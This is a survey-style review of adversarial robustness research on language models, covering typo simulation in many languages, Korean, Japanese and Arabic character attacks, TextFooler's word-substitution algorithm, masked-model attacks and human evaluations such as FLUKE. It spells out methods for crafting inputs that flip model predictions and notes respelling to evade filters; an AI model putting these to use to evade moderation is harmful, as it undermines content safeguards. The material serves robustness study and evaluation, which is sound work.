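Character attacks on English add, remove or change letters, because letters are both what people type and what appears in the text. Typing and text do not correspond this way in every writing system. In Korean, each keystroke adds a letter to a block that represents a syllable. Japanese typists enter the sound of a word and then choose characters for it. Arabic text usually leaves out short vowels, so an attacker can add marks for them without changing any letters.

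| Language | What a small edit changes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | A letter | ideas → ideaa |
| Korean | A letter inside a syllable block | 감 (gam) → 검 (geom) |
| Japanese | A Roman letter typed before conversion | sanka, 参加 → sanak, 三亜k |
| Arabic | A vowel mark above or below a letter | كتب ("he wrote" or "books") → كُتُب ("books") |

Edits designed for English carry over fairly well to other alphabets. *TAPE* (2022), a Russian benchmark, uses keyboard typos from a general list of perturbations. *Another Dead End for Morphological Tags?* (2023) tests four common misspellings only in languages that use the Latin alphabet, but says the method should work in any alphabetic script.

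Most of the evidence beyond English concerns typing errors, which researchers have tested in at least fourteen other languages. They usually insert the errors at random, though the Polish proxy-model study and the code-mixing attacks use deliberately chosen edits. Most of the models tested are open models with 20 billion parameters or fewer. Few studies check whether readers still understand the text, and almost none cover inflection.

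### Typing errors in twelve languages

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, simulate typing in twelve languages with a program called MulTypo. It is a blind attack that adds one error at a time:

1. It picks a word with a probability proportional to the square root of the word's length. A 16-letter word is twice as likely to get an error as a 4-letter word.
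2. It picks a position in the word. The first letter never changes, and the weight rises evenly from 0.1 for the second letter to 0.2 for the last. In "ideas", the last letter has a one-in-three chance.
3. It inserts a letter with a probability of 15.25%, or replaces, deletes or swaps letters with a probability of 28.25% each.

The program replaces a character with one from the key directly to its left or right on that language's keyboard. On an English keyboard "t" can become "r" or "y", but on a German one it can become "r" or "z". Two letters can trade places only if different hands type them, as in "furioulsy". The program leaves numbers alone, since changing them could change the correct answer.

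At least 15 people per language judged whether the errors looked natural. The English raters accepted an average of 10 of 15 MulTypo sentences as natural, compared with 4.8 of 15 sentences with random edits. MulTypo did significantly better in every language except Arabic, where random edits scored slightly higher. The ratings for Armenian, Bengali and Georgian deserve less weight because more than half of the raters had only a basic knowledge of the language.

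Zhao and colleagues tested 18 models from three families. The table shows the relative decrease in score across all tasks when the number of errors was 10% of the number of words. A negative number means the score rose.

| Language | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | −2.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| Greek | −0.2% | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| German | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| French | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
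| Arabic | 9.7% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| Hindi | 9.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Russian | 11.9% | 4.7% | 15.8% |
| Bengali | 10.6% | 17.5% | 5.9% |

Performance fell most, on average, in Bengali, Russian and Hindi. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models are more robust in languages with plenty of training data and the Latin script, and that English is consistently among the most robust. But Qwen's performance fell more in English than in German, French, Russian or Arabic, and Greek did about as well as German despite its non-Latin script. The languages were also not all tested on the same tasks. For example, the mathematics test, one of the most sensitive to typos, did not include Greek.

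On that test, Qwen's accuracy fell from about 40% to about 27% at an error rate of 70%. Its accuracy on natural language inference hardly changed at an error rate of 10%. When the source text contained errors, Gemma models translated more reliably from English than into English, so they seem to cope better with misspelt English than with other misspelt languages.

Typos lowered scores less in larger Gemma models. At a typo rate of 10%, the relative decrease was 9.9% for the smallest model and 3.7% for the largest. Qwen showed no such trend, with decreases of 5.7%, 8.2% and 5.7% from smallest to largest. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised scores but did not reduce the loss from typos.

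MulTypo may understate the harm from real errors. Zhao and colleagues compared it with random edits and with changes from Wikipedia's revision history, using one Gemma model, five tasks and three error rates. They describe MulTypo's effect as generally between the other two, but in their scores it did the least harm in 12 of the 15 comparisons. On the mathematics task at a 40% error rate, accuracy was 42.7% with MulTypo, 36.2% with the Wikipedia changes and 26.0% with random edits. Some of the Wikipedia changes replace a word with one of a different meaning, which may explain part of the difference between them and MulTypo.

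### Korean errors inside the syllable

MulTypo doesn't cover Korean, whose letters, called jamo, combine into square blocks. Each block has an initial consonant, a vowel and sometimes a final consonant. The block 감 (gam) contains ㄱ (g), ㅏ (a) and ㅁ (m). Lee and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, show that an error inside a block can have two kinds of result:

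- **Another valid syllable.** The word 감기 (gamgi) means "a cold". The key for ㅓ (eo) is next to the key for ㅏ, and pressing it by mistake turns 감 into 검, which on its own can mean "sword". The result, 검기, contains only well-formed syllables, so a reader has to use the context to notice the error.
- **A stray letter.** The word 나사 (nasa) means "screw". In one altered exam question, an extra ㅅ (s) turned it into 나ㅅ사, with a single consonant standing between two complete syllables.

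The second example is less realistic than the first. Standard Korean typing software would attach the first ㅅ to the syllable before it and produce 낫사, which has no stray letter. An extra consonant at the start of a word can leave a stray letter, but the simulation probably produces more stray letters than real typing does.

Lee and Lee altered 5% to 25% of the syllables in KMMLU, a collection of 35,030 Korean exam questions with four options each. They left the options unchanged. They replaced letters, deleted final consonants, repeated letters and changed the order of letters within a syllable. A fifth edit removed 5% to 25% of the spaces. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five levels of alteration.

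| Model | Clean | Letter replaced | Final consonant deleted | Letter repeated | Letters reordered | Spaces removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EXAONE 3.5 2.4B | 41.9 | 39.1 | 38.9 | 40.6 | 38.4 | 41.7 |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | 47.2 | 43.7 | 43.3 | 45.3 | 41.4 | 46.9 |
| A.X 3.1 Light | 49.5 | 46.2 | 45.6 | 48.5 | 46.2 | 49.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.5 | 46.8 | 46.3 | 49.2 | 46.4 | 50.4 |

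The losses look small partly because random guessing scores 25%. The larger EXAONE model lost 5.8 points when the letters in its input were reordered, which is about a quarter of its margin over guessing. It lost 10 points at the highest level.

Losing part of a word appears to matter more than having a stray letter in the text. Deleting a final consonant lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.2 points, even though it always produces a well-formed syllable, while repeating a letter, which leaves a stray one beside an intact syllable, lowered them by at most 1.9 points.

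Lee and Lee compared their categories with 729,755 real Korean input errors. The categories covered 99.1% of the keyboard errors, but 43.5% of the keyboard errors involved spacing, which hardly affected the models. The average user's typing would therefore probably do less harm than the letter edits suggest. The comparison shows that the categories occur in real typing, but not that the program produces realistic examples of each.

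The effect was larger on mathematics problems without answer options. Replacing letters lowered Qwen's accuracy on these problems from 34.0% to 26.6%, a relative decrease of 22%, compared with 7% on the exam questions. Lee and Lee found the same general pattern on the exam questions with two larger models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3 235B.

A grammar-correction program helped little. It often left valid but wrong syllables unchanged, and it turned a badly damaged question about "accounting information" into one about "information". Having the models reason step by step raised their scores on altered questions, but also on clean ones. For three of the four models, replacing letters lowered scores by more points with this reasoning than without it.

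Lee and Lee train a small classifier to detect typos from a model's internal state and use step-by-step reasoning only for the questions it flags. This shortened the output by about 37% on average. On questions with replaced letters, the method kept about four-fifths of the gain from reasoning for the EXAONE models, but only about a quarter for Qwen. It also requires access to the model's internal state, which commercial services rarely provide.

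### Japanese conversion errors

People usually type the Japanese word 参加 ("participation") as "sanka" in Roman letters. A program called an input method editor turns this into syllabic characters and offers words with that sound. One wrong keystroke can therefore change several characters, and a person can type the right sound but choose the wrong word.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026) define five types of error. They tested eleven models on 384 multiple-choice questions, altering about 10% of the characters or words that each type of error could affect. Average accuracy on clean text was 60.9%.

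| Error | Example | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two typed letters trade places | "sanka" becomes "sanak": 参加 → 三亜k (nonsense) | 56.2% |
| One typed letter replaces another | "noseru" becomes "nosetu": 乗せる ("place on") → の節 ("phrase") | 54.2% |
| The typist picks the wrong homophone | "sanka": 参加 → 酸化 ("oxidation") | 60.5% |
| The typist enters English in Japanese mode | minecraft → みねcらft | 60.9% |
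| Letters or digits take their wide form | AI → ＡＩ | 61.0% |

Errors made before conversion caused nearly all of the loss in accuracy. They lowered it by 11 to 12 points on questions of everyday knowledge and by 2 to 4 points on academic questions. People would probably notice many of these errors, because the converted text is nonsense. Wrong homophones are easier to overlook, but they had little effect. In one question about a game console, 現在 ("currently") became 原罪 ("original sin"), and the model still answered correctly.

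The last three results are weaker evidence of robustness than they seem. The last two edits change only Roman letters or digits, and the homophone edit changes only words on a prepared list, so many questions may have stayed the same. The sample is also small. One model scored 3.7 points higher with wide letters than on clean text, a difference of 14 questions that is more likely noise than a benefit.

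The simulation of keystrokes is also rough, because it replaces a consonant with another consonant or a vowel with another vowel regardless of how close the keys are. A more realistic program would combine MulTypo's keyboard model with Japanese conversion. The same applies to Chinese, which people often type by sound. Mibayashi and Ohshima cite READIN, a Chinese benchmark that covers such input errors as well as speech recognition errors.

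### Arabic vowel marks, conjunctions and paraphrases

*Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* tests six attacks on five models of the BERT type. The models classified Arabic tweets as positive or negative. Three of the attacks change characters:

- The first inserts vowel marks, which can turn a word into another word with the same letters.
- The second replaces letters with similar ones. Several Arabic letters, such as ح, ج and خ, differ only in their dots.
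- The third changes spellings to imitate another dialect.

Two attacks change words, starting with those that SHAP ranks as most important to the model's prediction. One takes replacements from AraBERT, an Arabic masked language model that is also one of the models attacked. The other replaces conjunctions and similar linking words with near-synonyms. In the published example, it replaces one Arabic word meaning "who" with another in "A friend is one who comforts you in times of hardship". The sixth attack paraphrases the whole text. The table gives accuracy in percent, with averages calculated from the published scores.

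| Attack | AraBERT | MARBERT | CaMeLBERT | mBERT | XLM-T | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 94 | 99 | 95 | 87 | 94 | 94 |
| Vowel marks | 2 | 94 | 15 | 45 | 65 | 44 |
| Similar letters | 0 | 86 | 17 | 48 | 73 | 45 |
| Dialect spelling | 91 | 97 | 64 | 65 | 80 | 79 |
| Word replacement | 81 | 60 | 71 | 48 | 50 | 62 |
| Conjunctions | 36 | 98 | 74 | 83 | 55 | 69 |
| Paraphrase | 14 | 14 | 22 | 28 | 11 | 18 |

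Paraphrasing did the most damage on average, followed by vowel marks and similar letters. This is surprising because the researchers fitted the character and word edits to each model but gave all five models the same paraphrases. A shared set would normally do less damage, as Morpheus's questions did when they were made for one model and used on another.

Accuracy most likely fell this far because many of the paraphrases did not keep the original sentiment. If a paraphrase removed every sign of sentiment, a model choosing between two equally common labels would still be right about half the time. Accuracies of 11% to 28% suggest that the paraphrases often pointed to the opposite label, or that the researchers kept mainly those that caused errors. The paraphrases came from a model built to summarise text, and the example about friendship lost the words "is one who comforts you". The paper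 reports similarity scores but no human check of meaning.

The vowel-mark results are easier to interpret, since the letters stay the same and Arabic readers are used to working out the vowels from context. But the original tweets had no vowel marks, so deleting the marks before classification would restore the tweets exactly. The paper instead reports results for adversarial training, which raised AraBERT's accuracy under this attack only from 2% to 23%. After adversarial training, accuracy on the paraphrases was between 48% and 67%, still close to guessing for some models.

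The most robust model depended on the attack. MARBERT best withstood the character edits and the change of conjunctions, possibly because its training data included many informal and mixed-script tweets. AraBERT best withstood word replacement, which may have been easier for it to handle because the attack used words to which AraBERT itself assigned high probability.

### Inflection in languages with many word forms

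Tan and colleagues designed Morpheus for English, where most words have only a few forms. A Finnish noun has about 15 cases in the singular and plural, which gives about 30 forms even without possessive endings. In one greedy pass, Morpheus would need about 20 queries to test five English verbs with four forms each, and about 150 to test five Finnish nouns. The number of possible sentences would rise from 1,024 to about 24 million.

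Keeping the lemmas also preserves meaning less reliably in such languages. In Russian, "Собака укусила мальчика" means "The dog bit the boy", while "Собаку укусил мальчик" means "The boy bit the dog". The lemmas and their order are the same and only the endings differ, so an attack that chose endings freely could reverse who did what to whom.

No one seems to have published a counterpart of Morpheus for Russian, Turkish or Finnish. The closest may be Alshemali and Kalita's 2019 attack on Arabic. *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* describes it as breaking grammatical rules by altering adjectives, which in Arabic agree with their nouns.

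*Experiments with adversarial attacks on text genres* (2021) compares English and Russian, but with an attack that replaces words with their neighbours in an embedding space. The attack succeeded on a larger share of the Russian texts, by about 15%. In Russian, these neighbours can include other forms of the same word, so the attack may sometimes have changed inflections by accident.

Grammar tests suggest where an inflection attack might succeed. *M-GATE* (2026) tests whether models can detect grammatical errors in 30 languages, with 100 difficult sentences for each. One Finnish sentence has "Thaimaaseen" instead of "Thaimaahan" for "to Thailand", an error that disappears in an English translation. In *UrBLiMP* (2025), a similar test for Urdu, most models scored above 92% on the marking of indirect objects but did considerably worse on agreement between verbs and objects. A model that misses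 such an error may still correctly answer a question that contains it, so researchers still need to test attacks on real tasks.

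## How these attacks differ from embedding-based and language-model-based substitution

Morpheus can change "scheduled" to "scheduling" but never to "planned", because it keeps the lemma. Embedding-based and language-model-based attacks substitute a different word that should mean roughly the same as the original or at least fit the sentence. The result often looks more normal than misspelt or ungrammatical text, but its meaning is more likely to have changed.

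### TextFooler

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which replaces words with near-synonyms until a classifier's prediction changes. The attack needs the classifier's score for each label but not its parameters.

The synonyms come from word embeddings. Ordinary embeddings place words close together if they occur in similar contexts, which is also true of opposites such as "good" and "bad". TextFooler therefore uses counter-fitted embeddings, a version that other researchers adjusted to pull synonyms together and push opposites apart. It measures closeness by cosine similarity. The attack works as follows:

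1. Delete each word w in turn and calculate its importance, F(X) − F(X without w), where F is the score for the correct label. If the deletion changes the answer, add the rise in the new label's score.
2. Discard stopwords and start with the most important remaining word.
3. Collect up to 50 words whose cosine similarity to it is above 0.7.
4. Remove candidates with a different part of speech.
5. Put each remaining candidate into the sentence, and remove it if a sentence encoder, which turns a whole sentence into one vector, gives the new sentence too low a similarity.
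6. If any candidate changes the classifier's answer, use the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original, and stop. Otherwise keep the candidate that lowers the correct label's score most and go to the next word.

In the paper's text, step 5 compares each new sentence with the original, but in the pseudocode it compares each new sentence with the version altered so far. Under the pseudocode, several small shifts in meaning could add up to a large one without any of them failing the check.

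TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%, changing 16.7% of the words and using an average of 166 queries per text. On natural language inference, accuracy fell from 89.4% to 4.0%. The ranking in step 1 accounts for much of the drop. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but chose them at random, accuracy on film reviews fell only to 68.3%.

Two native English speakers then labelled original and altered texts. Their labels for the two versions agreed in 92% of cases for film reviews and 85% for inference. Some of the remaining changes are obvious errors, such as when TextFooler changed "shows the ransom money" to "testify the ransom money", using a synonym for the wrong sense of "show". Jin and colleagues also warn that a small shift in content matters more in some tasks than in others. In inference, for example, replacing "a kid" with "a girl"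 can change the label, because a text that mentions a kid running doesn't imply that a girl is running.

### Candidates from a masked language model

TextFooler looks up the same neighbours for a word wherever it occurs. BERT-Attack and BAE, both from 2020, and CLARE, from 2021, instead ask a masked language model which words suit a particular place in the sentence:

- BAE hides a word and takes the words that BERT considers most probable in the gap. It can also insert a new word next to an existing one.
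- BERT-Attack leaves the word visible and takes BERT's predictions for that position, so the original word influences the candidates.
- CLARE hides a word and fills the gap, but it can also insert a word or merge two neighbouring words into one.

All three then query the target model to find out which candidates do the most damage.

This avoids errors such as "testify the ransom money", because a masked language model would give "testify" a low probability there. But it creates a new problem. When BAE hides a word, the model ranks each candidate w by

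P(w | the rest of the sentence)

and the hidden word does not appear in this expression. In "The actors gave … performances", both "convincing" and "forgettable" fit. The search makes matters worse because a word that reverses the sentiment is also likely to lower the score for the original label, so the attack tends to select it.

A sentence-similarity check removes only some of these candidates, because two sentences that differ in one word usually have similar vectors. Jin and colleagues found that their encoder was less sensitive to changes of meaning in sentences shorter than about 20 words.

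Here is one invented film review after each kind of attack:

| Attack | "The actors gave convincing performances" becomes |
| --- | --- |
| Character edit | The actors gave convnicing performances |
| Inflection change | The actor give convincing performance |
| Embedding substitution | The actors gave persuasive performances |
| Masked-model substitution | The actors gave forgettable performances |

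The last version is good English, but it is a negative review. A classifier that changes its answer to "negative" is right, so the last version is not an adversarial example. The misspelt and ungrammatical versions look worse but are still clearly positive.

The table compares the four kinds of attack more generally.

| | Character edit | Inflection change | Embedding substitution | Masked-model substitution |
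| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Examples | HotFlip, Charmer | Morpheus | TextFooler | BERT-Attack, BAE, CLARE |
| Source of candidates | An alphabet, keyboard map or set of look-alikes | A dictionary of word forms | Neighbours in a space of word embeddings | Words predicted from the context |
| What stays fixed | Most of the word's letters | Lemma, part of speech, word order | Part of speech and approximate meaning | The surrounding words |
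| Access to the target | None, scores or gradients | Scores or output text | Scores | Scores |
| Fluency | Low, with misspelt words | Low, with real words in the wrong form | Mixed | Usually high |
| Typical failure | An unreadable word or a different real word | A new tense or number that changes the answer | The wrong sense of a word, or the wrong form | A different or opposite meaning |

### Similar searches, different candidates

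Morpheus differs from TextFooler in its source of candidate words rather than its search. Both run a greedy search that queries the target model. Morpheus goes through the sentence in order while TextFooler starts with the most important words, but either could use the other's order. TextAttack's version of Morpheus uses a different search from the original program, but it is still an inflection attack because it takes its candidates from a dictionary of word forms.

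However, the candidate sets can overlap. A word's other inflected forms are often among its nearest neighbours in an embedding space, and TextFooler's part-of-speech filter accepts "compares" as a replacement for "compare" because both are verbs. Morris and colleagues ran a grammar checker on 3,115 texts altered by TextFooler and an earlier synonym attack. Errors such as "want to knew", "can't compares" and "a grates, lanky flick" were far more common after the attacks. The total number of errors in five categories that involve the wrong form of a word rose from 57 to 935.

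One of their best examples is also an inflection change that Morpheus could have made. Changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" made BERT classify a negative review as positive.

An attack can also use embeddings without replacing one word with another. Eger and Benz's visual attack replaces a character with one of its neighbours in a learned space, much as TextFooler does with words, and their phonetic attack uses another learned space to filter respellings. Closeness in Eger and Benz's two spaces means similar appearance or pronunciation, so a reader who recognises the altered word recovers the original. TextFooler's neighbours are different words, and recognising one doesn't help the reader recover the original.

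Conversely, an attack can replace words without embeddings or a language model. Yin and colleagues' word-choice errors use WordNet synonyms, which change the lemma and so can go wrong in the same way as TextFooler's candidates.

### Whether ordinary people could make these substitutions

Eger and Benz consider it implausible that people who send spam or post abuse would use high-level attacks such as word substitution, because these people lack the model access needed to find a harmful substitution. They would also need resources such as dictionaries or word embeddings.

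Eger and Benz report in a footnote that one of their reviewers defended high-level attacks on other grounds. The reviewer argued that because these attacks leave the text uncorrupted, they show that a model is brittle even under "normal" circumstances. Fluent changes are therefore worth studying even if nobody uses them to evade a filter, since ordinary users also choose between synonyms.

Much of the argument about access concerns how the attacker searches for a change. Charmer needs about two thousand queries to choose one letter in a short text, and an ordinary user couldn't run that search either. People can also replace a word with a synonym without using embeddings or queries. Whether a change is realistic therefore depends on both its linguistic level and how the attacker selects it, so the fair comparison is between random misspelling and random rewording.

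The point about resources has also become weaker since 2020, because anyone with access to a chat system can now ask it to reword a post. But Eger and Benz are probably right that someone who wants people to understand a post and a filter to miss it will often respell the offensive word. Respelling keeps the word recognisable, while a synonym may weaken the insult.

### Stricter checks on meaning and grammar

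Morris and colleagues tested how well TextFooler and GeneticAttack, a synonym attack from 2018, preserve meaning. In earlier surveys, people had rated how "similar" two texts were. Morris and colleagues suspected that this made the results too generous, because people may call texts similar if only a few words differ. They instead asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both well below 4 ("agree").

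They then used human ratings to set stricter limits for TextFooler. A replacement word needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to the original, the new sentence needed a similarity of 0.98, and a grammar checker had to find no new errors. The average rating for meaning rose to about 4, and the attack's success rate against BERT on five datasets fell from 85–95% to 5–15%.

To separate the effect of these limits from that of the search, Morris and colleagues ran each search method under each set of limits. GeneticAttack uses a genetic search and TextFooler a greedy one. These are the results for BERT on film reviews:

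| Limits | Search | Success rate | Words changed | Queries per text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TextFooler's | Greedy | 91.1% | 18.9% | 77 |
| TextFooler's | Genetic | 95.0% | 17.2% | 3,226 |
| Stricter | Greedy | 10.6% | 11.1% | 27 |
| Stricter | Genetic | 12.0% | 11.0% | 4,432 |

Changing the limits lowered the success rate by more than 80 percentage points, while changing the search made a difference of at most 4 points. TextFooler's original paper reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack's, but this came from looser limits, since TextFooler's search is slightly weaker. The search mattered more in Yin and colleagues' experiments with grammatical errors, where genetic search was often nearly twice as effective as greedy search.

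Of the three stricter limits, the one on word similarity lowered the success rate most. Removing it raised the rate on film reviews from 10.6% to 52.9%, while removing the limit on sentence similarity raised it to 28.7% and removing the grammar check raised it to only 11.6%. The grammar check had little effect presumably because the other two limits had already excluded most ungrammatical replacements.

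The stricter limits probably reject some good synonyms, so the true share of texts with a valid adversarial example may be higher than these rates. The rates also cover only one source of candidates. Morris and colleagues conclude that BERT is relatively robust to current synonym attacks when the attacks must preserve meaning and grammar, but they leave open how robust it is to paraphrases that meet the same standard.

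Unsound examples may also add little when used for training. When Jin and colleagues added TextFooler's output to BERT's training data, BERT's accuracy on film reviews under a new attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7%. Morris and colleagues averaged five training runs and found no significant change in robustness, whether the added examples came from TextFooler or from the stricter version.

### How people judge the altered texts

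Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) made the largest comparison of human judgements in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* They ran nine word-replacement attacks from TextAttack on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and showed 378 people the texts from successful attacks, which were film, restaurant and other service reviews of at most 50 words. Participants labelled each text as positive or negative and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. They also compared altered texts with their originals and rated from 1 to 4 how well the meaning was preserved.

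| Source of candidates | Attack | Labelled correctly | Judged computer-altered | Meaning kept (1–4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original text) | – | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |
| Word embeddings | TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| | Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| | FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| | IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| Databases of word meanings | PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
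| | PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| Masked language model | BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| | BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| | CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |

How often the correct label survives depends closely on where an attack gets its replacement words. The four attacks that use embeddings all score between 84% and 88%, although FGA and IGA use evolutionary searches and the other two use greedy ones. PSO also uses an evolutionary search, but it doesn't use embeddings and scores only 63.5%. Embeddings have an advantage here because counter-fitting separates antonyms, the distinction that matters most in a sentiment test.

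People judge the sentiment of texts altered by BAE and CLARE little more accurately than the 50% expected from guessing. If every altered text either kept or clearly reversed its sentiment, and people judged these texts as accurately as the originals, a score of 55.4% would mean that about 43% had reversed. Some were probably unclear rather than reversed, but unclear texts aren't valid adversarial examples either. BERT-Attack does better, perhaps because BERT still receives the original word as input.

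Despite this, people suspected BAE's texts less often than texts from any other attack except FGA. Fluency and preservation of meaning are therefore different properties, and testing only one can lead researchers to prefer the wrong attack.

Dyrmishi and colleagues report that people disagreed with the official label for 28% of the altered texts and 11% of the originals, so the attacks increased disagreement by only about 17 percentage points. They sampled texts evenly across levels of alteration, so the averages don't show how often each attack's ordinary output fails.

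Their results on grammar are puzzling. They conclude that people were less suspicious of texts with grammatical errors, and that people found fewer errors in texts with more changed words, while an automatic checker found more. CLARE had the highest share of texts with errors when people saw only the altered version, but the lowest share of added errors when they also saw the original. BERT-Attack showed the opposite pattern.

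A likely explanation is that the analysis reversed the answers to one question. The question was "Does the text respect grammar rules?", so "yes" means no errors. If the paper counted "yes" as an error, all these results should be reversed, and they then make sense. People would have suspected 73.0% of the altered texts they considered ungrammatical and 44.6% of those they considered grammatical.

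### Whether the same checks suit ungrammatical text

A grammar checker would reject "When are the suspended team schedule to returned?" and most of the learner errors in Yin and colleagues' attack. It might also flag correct dialect sentences. Using this check in a test of whether a model understands learners or dialect speakers would remove the sentences the test is meant to cover. Morris and colleagues allow for this by not expecting misspellings to be grammatical.

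These attacks must still preserve meaning, which rules out grammatical edits such as changing "Who leads the company?" to "Who led the company?" But an automatic similarity threshold may be a poor way to check whether damaged text keeps its meaning. A sentence encoder can be sensitive to misspellings, so it might give a readable sentence a low similarity to its original. Having people answer the altered question avoids this problem.

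Measuring how suspicious readers find a text also requires a different baseline. Dyrmishi and colleagues compare altered reviews with unaltered ones, but simulated learner English should be compared with real learner English, which some readers may also attribute to a computer. Simulated dialect should likewise be compared with real dialect, and speakers of that dialect should be the judges.

Whether people notice a change matters only in some situations. Dyrmishi and colleagues left out character attacks because people notice them easily and spelling tools can reverse them. Noticeable changes would be a serious weakness in a phishing email, which has to look genuine. But someone who posts a disguised insult doesn't need to hide the disguise from readers.

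### FLUKE: one test across the levels

The attacks in the preceding comparisons usually ran on different tasks, with different amounts of change. FLUKE, by Otmakhova and colleagues, applies 17 kinds of change to the same tasks and checks them with people. It never queries the model under test to choose a change, so it measures ordinary sensitivity and not the worst case. The changes are:

- **Spelling and typography:** one letter added, dropped or swapped; different capital letters; different punctuation.
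- **Word formation:** a simple word becomes a derived word or a compound.
- **Syntax:** an active sentence becomes passive, two names trade places, or "and" or "or" introduces an extra word.
- **Meaning:** a synonym, broader term, narrower term, idiom or invented word replaces a word, or the sentence gains a negation.
- **Discourse:** a linking word changes, or a word that expresses an opinion appears.
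- **Variety:** the text becomes casual English or Singlish.
- **Possible bias:** the text gets longer or shorter, or uses old-fashioned words or names and objects from other regions.

Otmakhova and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to make each change. For example, when they asked for a compound word in "Joe raced against Steven because he thought it would be easy", the model replaced "easy" with "a no-brainer". They discarded texts whose edit distance from the original was too large for the intended change.

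Crowd workers then checked the altered texts for four classification tasks in two stages. They first judged whether the change was correct and the result fluent. Most kinds of change passed at least 70% of the time, with casual rewrites at 93%, but derived words passed only 50% of the time. Other workers then relabelled the altered texts, which showed that negation had changed the correct label in 53% of the sentiment examples.

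For two generation tasks, the researchers did the second check themselves and used only the kinds of change that had proved reliable. They rejected a mathematics problem in which "blue birds" had become "sprat birds", because it was unclear whether the sprat birds should be included in the total number of blue birds. Each test contains about 100 examples per task.

The six tasks were recognising names, working out what a pronoun refers to, finding contradictions in a dialogue, classifying sentiment, solving school mathematics problems and following detailed instructions. Otmakhova and colleagues tested BERT, GPT-2 and T5 on the classification tasks only. They tested the 2024 models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, and the 2025 models GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, on all six.

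The score counts any change in correctness. If o_i is 1 when the model answers original example i correctly and 0 when it doesn't, and m_i is the same for the altered version, then over N examples

U = (100 / N) × Σ |m_i − o_i|

A model that loses five correct answers out of 100 and gains five others has U = 10%, although its accuracy hasn't changed. For names, the formula uses F1 instead of 0 or 1. The table gives U in percent, averaged over the models, for ten of the changes.

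| Change | Names | Pronouns | Dialogue | Sentiment | Mathematics | Instructions | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spelling | 5.0 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 5.8 | 4.0 |
| Punctuation | 7.8 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 8.7 | 4.2 |
| Capital letters | 11.5 | 7.6 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 9.1 | 6.0 |
| Derived word | 4.6 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.9 | – | – | 3.7 |
| Compound word | 4.3 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 3.8 | – | – | 4.5 |
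| Word replacement | 6.5 | 9.2 | 6.1 | 4.1 | 1.8 | 8.3 | 6.0 |
| Active to passive | 7.7 | 26.2 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 2.6 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Casual style | 8.8 | 15.8 | 7.2 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 8.7 |
| Singlish | 8.5 | 15.8 | 11.1 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 12.8 | 9.6 |
| Negation | 7.4 | 24.4 | 30.0 | 19.1 | 12.8 | 23.2 | 19.5 |

The last column averages the six task scores. The paper's summary gives different figures, such as 2.7 for capital letters, which don't match its task results. The scores for casual style on names also need caution, because they are identical to those for length changes in four of the eight models.

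Otmakhova and colleagues conclude that natural, fluent changes do more harm than corrupted spelling. The figures support this for passives, casual style and Singlish, and more weakly for word replacement, but derived and compound words did about as much harm as misspellings. GPT-5, the newest model, shows a similar pattern, with averages of 3.8 for spelling, 5.1 for Singlish, 6.4 for word replacement and 7.2 for casual style.

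But FLUKE's spelling test makes a very small change, while a casual or Singlish version may alter most of a sentence. The results therefore don't show that fluent changes do more harm when the same amount of text is altered. Zéroe's heavier misspellings, for example, reduced RoBERTa to near-chance performance on some tasks. Word replacement in FLUKE is the fairer comparison because it also tends to change one word, but its lead is only 2 percentage points. With about 100 examples, a score of 6% has a confidence interval of roughly 3% to 12%. Word replacement also includes invented words, which aren't really fluent.

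Negation did by far the most harm, but it usually changes the sentence's meaning. A model that fails this test has often missed a real difference rather than been misled by an irrelevant one.

The claim that larger models are more robust only to superficial changes is too strong for the data. On mathematics problems, U was lower for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 than for the 8-billion one, falling from 10% to 2% for spelling, but also from 16% to 6% for casual style and from 12% to 1% for word replacement. Only negation stayed hard, with U falling from 22% to 17%. The largest version, with 405 billion parameters, was no more robust on average than the 70-billion one.

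The reasoning models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, did worse than the other large models at recognising names, perhaps partly because of random variation. Otmakhova and colleagues ran both at a temperature of 1, at which a model can give different answers to the same input, and the other large models at 0. For DeepSeek R1, 16 of the 17 changes gave a score between 8% and 15% on names, as one would expect if many of its answers varied even without the changes. Running the unaltered texts twice would show how much of the score is due to the changes.

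## How small edits affect the tokenizer and the model, and which encodings resist them

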